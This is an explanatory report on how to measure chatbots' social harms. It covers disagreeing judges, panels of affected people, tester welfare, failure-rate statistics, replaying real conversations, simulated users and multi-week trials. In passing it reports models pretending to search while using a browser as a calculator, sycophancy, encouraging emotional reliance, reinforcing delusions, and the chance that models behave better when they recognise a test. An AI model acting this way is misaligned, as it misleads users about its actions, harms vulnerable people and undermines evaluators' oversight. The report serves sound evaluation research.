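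The HarmBench classifier, a program built for scoring attacks, missed several of Llama 3's fake news stories and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged many of Llama 3's refusals, mostly refusals to help make bombs or other weapons. The gap measured with the HarmBench classifier could be due to chance, but a company could still have picked whichever judge suited it.

Larger differences were more reliable. When Wan and colleagues tried a second, much more effective attack, every judge ranked it far above the first. They recommend stating the definition of harm and the cutoff, checking the judge against a human-labelled sample, and using more than one judge for comparisons.

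The study's own human labels came from one person, who could tell whether computer code would work but not always whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was true. The prompts dealt mainly with obvious wrongdoing such as weapons and hacking. Automated judges would probably disagree more about a condescending remark than about requests like these, since people do.

### Two panels for the career-advice chatbot

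Suppose the company shows 100 pairs of conversations to two panels, one of five recent graduates of less prestigious universities and one of five corporate recruiters. Each panel decides by majority vote whether a pair is a failure. The graduates mark 24 pairs as failures and the recruiters mark 16, so the company reports an average failure rate of 20%.

Both panels objected to only six of these pairs. The graduates objected to another 18, mostly because both applicants get the same list of jobs but only one is told to be "realistic" or "prove yourself". The recruiters objected to another ten because the chatbot left out an employer that they know would have considered the applicant. At least one panel therefore objected to 34 pairs. The average would also be 20% if both panels had marked the same 20 pairs, but then the company might have only one problem to fix.

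Averaging can hide as much within a single pair. Suppose the judges use a scale from 1 (definitely not a failure) to 4 (definitely a failure).

| Pair and panel | Graduates' average | Recruiters' average | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Prove yourself", five graduates and five recruiters | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Confusing salary figures, five graduates and five recruiters | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| "Prove yourself", two graduates and eight recruiters | 4 | 1 | 1.6 |

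The first two pairs have the same overall score. Everyone is unsure about the salary figures, and a clearer rule might settle the matter. But the graduates are certain that "prove yourself" is demeaning, and the recruiters are certain that it isn't. With eight recruiters and two graduates, the phrase's score drops to 1.6 even though no one has changed their mind, and the company would probably ignore it.

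The company should therefore report the two panels separately and read their reasons before deciding. The decision is easy here because the chatbot would be no less useful without a phrase that it uses for only one of two equally qualified people. It is harder if the graduates also object to accurate warnings about employers, which do not count as failures under the longer brief. No scoring method can determine whether to keep that rule, so someone at the company has to decide and explain why.

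### Members are not representatives

The five graduates can't speak for everyone who went to a less prestigious university. Other graduates didn't choose them, and people who volunteer to test a chatbot for prejudice may be unusually sensitive to it. The researchers in the Korean study looked for people with bad experiences, which makes sense for finding harms but not for estimating how many graduates would object.

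Members of a group also disagree with one another. One of the Korean participants hoped to show other graduates of regional universities that "you can make it if you work hard". Some other participants might have marked a chatbot down for saying the same thing. Members can also be too lenient. Several participants felt hurt by replies that used statistics to support the stereotype, but made themselves rate them as safe because the replies seemed factual.

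The objection is correct that a company can't claim regional graduates have approved its chatbot because five of them did. That is a poor reason to leave them off the panel, though, because the usual alternative is a panel of employees, who represent those graduates even less. Affected people can serve as witnesses, explaining what a remark means to them and pointing out what others have overlooked. To learn how common their views are, the company would have to survey a representative sample of graduates.

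Recruiting members who differ from one another also helps. A panel for the career-advice chatbot might include someone who resents the idea of university rankings and someone who happily chose her local university and is tired of being pitied for it. Recruiting community leaders requires particular care. A rabbi or an imam has seen many more people in crisis than most believers have, but also has a professional interest in whether people turn to clergy.

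### Pay and protection

Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. They promised full payment to anyone who stopped early, so nobody had to keep reading insults to get paid. The *STAR* researchers paid by the hour, at or above the local living wage, which removed the incentive to rush. Both arrangements suit this work better than paying per successful attack, which would reward testers for pushing themselves too far and for calling doubtful replies harmful.

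The faith leaders received meals and information about AI but no money. Lutz and Weyl explain that many clergy can't accept payment and that unpaid participation is normal at interfaith events. The same arrangement would be a bad choice for the career-advice chatbot, where unpaid graduates would be helping a company improve a product it plans to sell.

Commercial testers may get much less protection than participants in a university study. Most of the companies described to Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One tester described his employer's attitude as "we have to take responsibility for maintaining our own mental health". Testers were often interns or recent graduates. At one company, men who disliked checking AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gradually gave the job to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. A company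 that recruits affected people could repeat this pattern by assigning all the misogynistic material to its few women and all the Islamophobic material to its few Muslim employees.

Researchers have started to treat this as a problem of working conditions. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024), a proposal for an academic workshop, includes testers' well-being among its main themes. The Korean researchers had staff trained in counselling psychology watch for distress during the sessions, and gave participants contact details for free counselling for a week afterwards. They didn't test which safeguards worked, and they doubt that this hands-on care would be practical on an industrial scale.

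Any company can afford some protections for its testers. It can tell them exactly what they may have to read, limit the length of each session and let them refuse a subject without losing work. It can also have one group attack the model and another judge the replies, so that nobody has to provoke an insult and then decide how bad it was. Any confidentiality agreement should let testers describe what they saw to a counsellor.

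## Estimating how often a harm will occur in use

When both panels agree that a reply is demeaning, the company knows that its career-advice chatbot can write demeaning replies, but not whether one in ten users will get one or one in ten million.

Red-teaming alone can't show how often a harm will occur in use, because testers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble. In the Korean study of regional universities, 52 of the 82 attacks succeeded, but that 63% success rate is not an estimate of how often ordinary conversations about those universities contain a stereotype.

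Developers give similar warnings about their own tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", meaning conversations with real users. Such tests are still useful for comparing two models on the same prompts.

An attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. If each try has a 1% chance of working, an attacker with 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of at least one success. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often call one system safer than another based on success rates that aren't comparable.

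### What a clean test can rule out

To estimate the failure rate among users, the company needs a random sample of their conversations. If it tests the chatbot on such a sample and finds no failures, the true rate could still be above zero, but the company can calculate a likely upper limit.

Call the true failure rate p. One test then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The company can look for the rate at which a completely clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

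(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a company runs n independent tests and finds no failures, it can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), because at any higher rate the tests would have turned up at least one failure more than 95% of the time. For large n, this bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Possible cases in a billion conversations |
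|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 3% | 30 million |
| 10,000 | about 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | about 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Ten thousand clean tests are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because they can't rule out 300,000 failures in use. That figure is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero.

The calculation also assumes that the judge recognises every failure. If the recruiter misses half of the condescending replies, the limit for 10,000 clean tests doubles to 0.06%.

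Repeating a prompt doesn't add an independent test. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, put 30 questions related to suicide to several chatbots, 100 times each. The 3,000 replies from each chatbot show precisely how it handles those 30 questions. But even if none of the replies had failed, and the questions had been a random sample of what users ask, the chatbot could still fail regularly on up to 9.5% of such questions, which is the limit for 30 independent tests.

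### When the tests don't resemble use

Suppose that in 1% of real conversations with the career-advice chatbot, the user says something like "I only went to a small college", and that the chatbot talks down to a fifth of these users. It then fails in 0.2% of conversations, or 2 million in a billion. If the company tests only tidy CVs, it may get 10,000 clean results and calculate that there are at most 300,000 cases. A million clean results from the same kind of test would make the estimate worse, because the calculated limit would fall to 3,000 while the true number stayed at 2 million.

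Tests can also make a product look worse than it is. Stamatis and colleagues compared test results with real conversations for Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. On tests about suicide and self-harm, Ash's failure rate ranged from 0.4% to 11.27%. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found three (0.015%) in which a user mentioned a risk of self-harm and received no crisis resources.

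It would be easy to conclude that the tests exaggerated the danger hundreds of times over. But the figures measure different things:

- The 11.27% is the average share of replies that answered the question directly, and it includes questions that clinicians considered low-risk. On the highest-risk questions, Ash answered directly only 0.17% of the time.
- The researchers tested the model without the separate safety system that also watches real conversations.
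- Most of the real conversations had nothing to do with self-harm. Among those that an AI judge flagged as possibly about suicide or self-harm, the failure rate was 0.38%, about 25 times higher.
- Clinicians read only conversations that the judge had flagged and the safety system had missed. The researchers therefore treat their figure as a lower bound.

The 0.38% figure is more relevant than the 0.015% figure to someone who might turn to Ash in a crisis, but a company that wanted to reassure the public would quote the lower one.

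### Comparing the treatment of two groups

A company can't count unequal treatment in this way, because no single reply is a failure. Suppose the chatbot recommends analyst posts to 50% of graduates from famous universities and to 45% of equally qualified graduates from other universities. The company needs enough replies to tell such a gap from chance. The usual formula for the number of replies in each group is:

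n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages as decimals, 0.50 and 0.45. The 1.96 sets the significance level, which limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the groups are treated alike. The 0.84 sets the power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. The part in square brackets reflects how much the replies vary by chance.

To tell a rate of 50% from one of 45%, the company needs about 1,560 replies per group. To tell 50% from 48%, it needs about 9,800, because the formula divides by the square of the gap. If a million graduates of less prestigious universities used the chatbot, even the two-point gap would mean that it didn't recommend an analyst post to 20,000 of them when it otherwise would have.

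At twelve pairs a day, 1,560 pairs would take one tester 130 working days. With their planned 300 pairs, the careers advisers could reliably detect only a gap of about 11 points or more if they analysed the two groups separately. To detect a much smaller gap, they would realistically have to use a program to send the CVs.

Analysing the conversations as pairs also reduces the number needed. Suppose the chatbot recommends an analyst post only to the famous university's graduate in 10% of pairs and only to the other graduate in 5%, and treats both alike in the rest. The gap is still five points, but about 470 pairs are enough to detect it. The company should use many different CVs, though, because it would learn little about how the chatbot treats nurses from 470 copies of one accountant's CV.

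Another problem is that making many small comparisons produces false alarms. If the company tests 20 pairs of universities separately in three languages, it makes 60 comparisons, and at the 5% significance level it should expect about three false alarms even if the chatbot is perfectly fair. It should choose its main comparison in advance and check any surprising gap with new conversations.

### Forecasting rare replies

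For failures that a judge can recognise in one reply, researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a small test. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, describe one in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that it nearly always refuses may still draw a harmful answer once in many thousands of tries. The researchers call the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. Much of the danger comes from the few prompts where this probability is highest, and the more users a model has, the more likely it is that someone will type one of them.

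Their method has four steps:

1. A model writes many requests for something dangerous, such as instructions for making chlorine gas.
2. The researchers calculate each request's chance of drawing a harmful answer. In most of the experiments they used the probability that the model assigned to one particular harmful sentence, which is much cheaper than collecting thousands of replies.
3. They take the ten highest chances and work out how quickly the worst chance rises as the number of requests grows.
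4. They extend this trend to the number of requests they expect in use.

If the worst request's chance of drawing the harmful answer is written as a power of ten, the size of the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose that chance is one in a million (10⁻⁶) for the worst of 100 requests and one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) for the worst of 1,000, so that the exponent shrinks by a third. If that continues, the chance will be about 1 in 460 for the worst of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A company could therefore forecast harmful answers in wider use even if it saw none in its test.

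When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. The share was 72% across all the sample sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A tenfold error is large, but the forecast is still more useful than a report that only says no failures were found.

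The forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers. That is doubtful for attackers, who change their approach when one fails. The forecasts also use only ten requests, so chance can affect them heavily. In the experiments, the forecasts covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test. A forecast from 1,000 requests to a billion, a million times as many, would go far beyond that evidence.

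For social harms, the second step is harder. A program can look for the word "bleach" in instructions for chlorine gas, but no keyword identifies condescension. An automated judge could read the replies instead, but it would need much more computation and make its own mistakes. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to reduce the computation with importance sampling, which deliberately produces more of the rare outcomes and then corrects for having done so. With 1,000 samples per prompt, its estimates mostly matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples. This improves the estimate for each prompt but doesn't show how often users type that prompt.

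### Replaying real conversations

A developer with an earlier model already in use has a record of what people type into it. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described "production evaluations", which are tests based on this record. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reported how well a method of this kind predicted failures in use, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

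The researchers took ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of failure, and a separate automated audit looked for new kinds. After the new model's release, the researchers graded real conversations with it in the same way and compared the failure rates. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

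The replays were good at predicting the direction of large changes. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of these cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests with hard prompts. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

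The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were less impressive. Williams and colleagues revised them after the model's release, but before looking at how it had behaved in use. Overall, the replays did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The table shows some of the results in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Kind of failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
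|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusions, mania or paranoia | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most worrying forecast for social harms is the one for emotional reliance. The rate was forecast to fall slightly but rose to about two and a half times its previous level. The forecast for the calculator trick was too low by a factor of 21. Forecasts were too low for eight of the 11 kinds of disallowed content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates for a company deciding whether to release a model.

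Williams and colleagues traced most of the largest errors to differences between their test setup and the real service, and think better engineering can fix many of them. Changes in what users typed mattered less. The method generates only one reply from the new model, so the earlier part of each conversation comes from the old one. This could hide a new model's habit of drawing people in over many messages, but simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

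Models seldom identify replays as tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it classified 5.1% of replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in a replay merely because it has identified the conversation as a test.

Red-teaming is still needed alongside replays, because replays miss very rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

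None of the 20 categories covers unequal treatment. OpenAI says the method could estimate any property of a model in use, so it could be adapted to measure unequal treatment too. The makers of the career-advice chatbot could replay each real request for advice twice, changing only the university, and compare the two replies. This would combine realistic wording with a fair comparison. A company with no earlier product would first have to collect conversations from a small trial.

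### What outsiders can do without the data

Outside testers generally can't replay private conversations, even if a developer lets them use the unreleased model. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains a million conversations that people agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT models.

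Forecasts based on WildChat, a set of conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024, were more accurate than one might expect from data that old. Williams and colleagues found that these forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

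The averages include some much larger errors. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger for the six kinds of failure most closely connected with AI agents, such as lying about the results of a tool, than for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting, so the collection would be a poor guide to a companion chatbot that people talk to every night.

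Outsiders also can't check how accurate WildChat is. Sheahan and Carroll could do so only because they had OpenAI's private data. If another company's users behave differently, an outside tester might be wrong by a factor of ten without knowing it. Developers could help by running such comparisons and publishing the errors, which wouldn't require releasing anyone's conversations.

### Published rates among users

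Developers sometimes publish figures from real use. In October 2025, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that in a given week, about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% expressed suicidal intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the newsletter Platformer estimated that there were 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others.

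These figures describe the state of the users, and don't show how often ChatGPT responded badly or whether it caused the distress. They also depend on whether one counts users or messages. In *About chatbot psychosis*, Raicu quotes OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is a seventh of the percentage of users who did. Both figures can be correct, because a person in crisis may also send many ordinary messages.

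Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* reported that, in OpenAI's tests from the same period, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 97% of tests on emotional reliance, up from 50% for the previous version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built these tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. An attached user may also have hundreds of exchanges in a week, most of them harmless. For both reasons, it would be wrong to apply the remaining 3% to the 1.2 million attached users and conclude that ChatGPT fails 36,000 of them a week.

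The rate Williams and colleagues measured for GPT-5.4 is closer to what the public would want to know, because it counts the model's failures in real conversations. About 0.03% of its replies encouraged emotional reliance. If these replies were spread evenly among users, a person who received 100 replies in a week would have about a 3% chance of getting at least one that week. In practice, they probably go mostly to people who talk to ChatGPT about their feelings, so fewer people would receive them but some would receive many. To check this, OpenAI would have to count how many users get such replies repeatedly, and it hasn't published that figure.

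## Testing for harms that build up over time or across society

Even a full count of the replies that encourage emotional reliance wouldn't show whether anyone had come to depend on ChatGPT. Dependence is a change in a person that usually takes weeks. A tester hired for an hour can get a chatbot to write something clingy, but in that time she won't become attached to it or have any reason to withdraw from her friends.

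A large British trial suggests that testing a model in a single session can miss effects that build up with repeated use. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal workings of a Llama model to make five versions, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. They had 2,028 adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. After four weeks, people who had used the warmer versions were more interested in AI companionship than those who had used the colder ones, and more inclined to believe that AI is conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on either.

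Delusions can also build up gradually, because the user and the chatbot reinforce each other. Suppose a man thinks he has found a hidden message in the prime numbers. The chatbot calls the idea promising, so he comes back with a bolder version, and 300 messages later they are discussing whom he should warn. A red-teamer who began a conversation by asking whom to warn might well get a sensible answer and miss the problem.

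### Harms that don't exist before release

Some slow harms are hard, but possible, to test for before release. A company can give a thousand volunteers access to an unreleased chatbot for a month and check whether they become lonelier. This takes time and money, but the test can last long enough for the harm to occur. Kirk and colleagues ran a similar trial with five versions of a chatbot that nobody could use outside the trial.

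Other harms appear only when many people use a model. Suppose the career-advice chatbot recommends the same ten employers to nearly every accounting graduate. This may be good advice for fifty testers, but if 100,000 graduates follow it, those employers will get more applications than they can read, and the advice will become bad. No pre-release test can produce that many applications, though the company could still foresee the problem by counting how often each employer appears in the chatbot's replies.

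*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) describes several risks that build up over time or across society, including effects on the labour market and "single points of failure". A flaw in a model that one hospital uses is a local problem, but it becomes a national one if most hospitals buy the same model, which they would do after its release.

### Replaying long conversations

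The simplest way to test a model in a long conversation is to fix the user's messages in advance. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took these messages from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm, such as delusional thinking, related to their chatbot use. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, mostly about 20 messages long. They had a newer model reply to each user message, and another model judged the replies for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or professing love. The table shows how often some of these behaviours occurred, in per cent.

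| Who wrote the replies | Delusional behaviour | Romantic or other relational behaviour | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2 | 67.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4o, in the replay | 50.3 | 36.0 | 6.7 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0 | 53.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6 | 11.1 | under 1 |

GPT-5.4 did much better than the original chatbots, but the comparison exaggerates its improvement. Moore and colleagues had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly, so almost any second attempt would look better. Even GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, behaved badly far less often in the replay. The researchers think part of that drop may come from features their test left out, such as memory of earlier conversations. If so, the replay may understate how often these behaviours occur in real products.

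Models also behaved worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time with the short history and 41.1% of the time with 350 earlier messages added. For GPT-5.4, an extra 100 messages raised delusional behaviour by about four percentage points, even after the researchers allowed for how the original chatbot had behaved in those messages. A developer that tests only short conversations will therefore tend to get reassuring results. Other researchers can't simply repeat the longer test because Moore and colleagues didn't release the logs, which were too long to anonymise reliably.

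As in OpenAI's replays, the user never reacts to the new model. If GPT-5.4 tells the man that his prime numbers contain no message, his next line may still thank the chatbot for believing in him. The test can't show whether the honest answer would have calmed him or sent him to a different chatbot. Eighteen people are also too few to represent everyone who might be harmed.

### Simulated users

An AI model that plays the user can react to what the chatbot writes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes 16-turn conversations between chatbots and 30 simulated people in distress. Each person appears both with and without a delusional belief, which becomes more prominent as the distress grows. This separates the effect of the delusion from that of the distress, which would be nearly impossible with real patients. The researchers also tried remedies, such as having the chatbot assess whether the user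 is delusional before it replies.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) covers more kinds of vulnerability. The researchers combined five psychiatric vulnerabilities, including psychosis, with six things a user might want from the conversation, such as approval for a risky decision. They tested nine chatbots with the resulting 30 simulated users and scored every turn to see where in a conversation the risk rose. They caution that these users are approximations written by a language model, and that nobody has calibrated them to real patients.

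It matters whether simulated users behave like real ones, and the evidence from more ordinary tasks is discouraging. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who worked through 165 tasks with AI agents. The simulators gave more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models weren't reliably more realistic users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) reports a large gap between real users and 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. The simulators missed some human behaviours and showed others that real users didn't.

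People asking for help with code are very different from people in a crisis, so these results don't show whether a simulated patient would make a chatbot look safer or less safe than it is. An overly agreeable one might accept a hotline number and calm down when a real person would have argued. Or it might follow its instructions to grow more deluded however well the chatbot responded. A developer could check by comparing how quickly beliefs escalate, and how people respond to being contradicted, in simulated conversations and in real logs like those of the 18 users.

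Until someone does this, simulated users are useful for finding bad replies and comparing remedies, but good results with them are only weak evidence that a model is safe. Simulated users also can't show how a model affects a person's life, such as whether the person starts neglecting friends.

### A month with a chatbot

Researchers need human participants to learn how chatbots affect people. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the best-known trials, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025). Over four weeks, 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), making nine groups of about 109 people. They measured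 loneliness, time spent with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

Fang and colleagues reported some differences between the groups in the first version of their paper, but no significant effects of the assigned mode or conversation type in a revised version. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

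The researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so the trial can't show that heavy use makes people lonely. Lonely people may instead talk to chatbots more. Since every participant used a chatbot, the trial also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

The voice and the topic may still matter despite the lack of significant effects. With the same 5% significance level and 80% power as in the career-advice calculation, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small, takes 392 people per group, and detecting a difference of 0.1 takes 1,568. Each mode in the OpenAI and MIT trial had about 327. Researchers need fewer people if they measure the same ones repeatedly, but this trial could easily have missed a subtle effect.

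Later trials were larger or had better comparisons. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people found the warmer versions of a chatbot 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only four points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet users of the warmer versions felt sadder about conversations ending, and this difference grew over the month. For every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependence. They found no measurable effect of warmth on participants' loneliness or mental health after four weeks.

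*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Participants discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a further group used none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for the neutral one, but they spent no less time with other people. The effect is small, but a red team would not find it, because it is a change in how users feel about their friends.

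Another trial is evidence against the idea that chatbots are unusually addictive. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared 21 days with a companion chatbot to 21 days of word games. Of the people who answered a follow-up survey, 62% had kept playing the word games and 22% had kept using the chatbot. But people assigned a companion may care much less about it than people who sought one out. Trials of the general population also inevitably reveal little about the most vulnerable users, and it would be hard to justify testing a sycophantic chatbot on people with psychosis.

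### Taking the chatbot away

People who have never used a chatbot are becoming rare, so researchers have begun asking existing users to stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States for *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for two weeks and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from other devices.

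The people who stopped for two weeks became about 0.1 standard deviations less lonely than the others and saw more people in person. They were still less lonely two weeks after the ban ended. Their working hours and general well-being didn't change measurably.

This is surprising because 84% of the participants mostly used ChatGPT for productivity. Some explained that when they went without it, they asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. A single recipe from a chatbot looks harmless on every test in this field, and probably is, but a few hundred may replace as many small conversations with other people.

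The result needs some caution because participants knew whether they had given up AI and might have expected to feel better for it. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although the estimates were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. About a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had broken the rules or admitted using AI, which would tend to make any effect look smaller.

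A more basic limit for a developer is that the method can't test a model nobody has used yet, because it shows what happens when people give up all the assistants they already use. It can still tell the developer which harms to look for in a trial of its next model.

### Field tests

*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues, as Weidinger and colleagues do, that evaluation has to go beyond a system's outputs. It calls the longer-term results of using a system second-order effects, and broader changes from AI's role in society third-order effects. To study these, it proposes combining red-teaming with field testing, in which hundreds or thousands of people use a system over days or weeks in conditions close to ordinary life. Red-teamers would find a weakness, and the field test would show whether it turns up in regular use and what people do as a result.

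Such a test could settle part of the two panels' disagreement over the career-advice chatbot's phrase "prove yourself". The company could recruit 800 job-seeking graduates of less prestigious universities, give half the existing chatbot and half a version without discouraging remarks, and compare the jobs they applied for after two months. If the first group applied for fewer analyst posts, the phrase does practical damage whether or not it offends anyone. Even if the two groups applied for the same jobs, the graduates might still reasonably find the phrase demeaning.

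*Reality Check* is a position paper, so it offers arguments and a plan but no results from a working system. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that others see this kind of testing as slow and expensive, and that the infrastructure for it does not exist. They propose shared testing hubs staffed by people from universities, industry and civil society. These hubs would help smaller companies in particular.

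They also concede that results from thousands of people don't automatically support conclusions about democracy, the economy or culture. One reason is that a trial changes only its participants' lives. When Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI, they could turn to friends who were willing to help. If most people in a society had stopped asking each other for help with things like recipes, those friends might be out of practice too. The trial's results could therefore make the effect look easier to reverse than it would be across a society. They could also make chatbots look more harmful than they are, if societies develop new habits to replace the old ones.

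Developers can test for some components of a society-wide harm before release. For example, a company can measure how similar a model's plots are by requesting a thousand of them. But it can't test whether publishers will get bored and start looking for something stranger, or whether readers will stop trusting that a person wrote the book.

### Acting before the long-term evidence arrives

Developers can object that evidence of this kind arrives too late to be useful. For *Living with AI Companions* (2026), researchers surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and tried to survey them again about a year later, but only 439 responded. After correcting statistically for the missing users, the researchers found that sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. But 63% is a large loss, and without random assignment, other causes are hard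 to rule out. If every release had to wait for a study like this, the models tested would be obsolete by the time the results came in. Meanwhile, people would keep using older models, which may be worse, and would miss any benefits of the new ones.

Developers can't wait for complete evidence of these harms before release, but some warning signs appear almost at once. In three experiments with a total of 2,405 people, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. They also found that, across 11 leading models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. A developer can measure how often a model does this without recruiting volunteers.

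Ibrahim and colleagues also found early signs. After one sycophantic conversation, people expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. In the three-week trial, the shift toward asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and lasted. A company could run the one-conversation version of this test on every candidate model in a few days.

A developer using a quick test would have to choose carefully what to measure. Going by first-session ratings, Kirk and colleagues would have favored the warmer chatbots, whose appeal faded as users' attachment grew. Developers typically train on such ratings. The group that had a single conversation also showed no sign of the later changes in people's beliefs about AI or their wish for AI companionship. A quick test that finds flattery is therefore informative, but one that finds no problem is little evidence that users won't become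 dependent. To test for dependence, a developer still needs a trial lasting several weeks.

Such a trial need not be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues would have paid participants about $40,000 in total if all 625 had finished every survey and kept to the rules. That figure excludes the researchers' time. An AI company would probably find it harder to spare the four weeks than the money.

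## Deciding whether to release

Whoever sets the release date also decides whether there is time for a four-week trial and what happens if it goes badly. By then the company has very different kinds of findings. Suppose the makers of the career-advice chatbot have a transcript in which it shows one user another user's CV. They have also measured a five-point gap in how often it recommends analyst posts to two groups of graduates. One careers adviser says the new version "sounds more discouraging somehow", although the people trying it out rate it higher than the old one.

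Almost any company would stop the release over the leaked CV. A company needs a rule for how large a gap should stop a release. The adviser's remark is the hardest to use, because it is vague and the ratings contradict it. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in April 2025 and followed the ratings.

### The GPT-4o update

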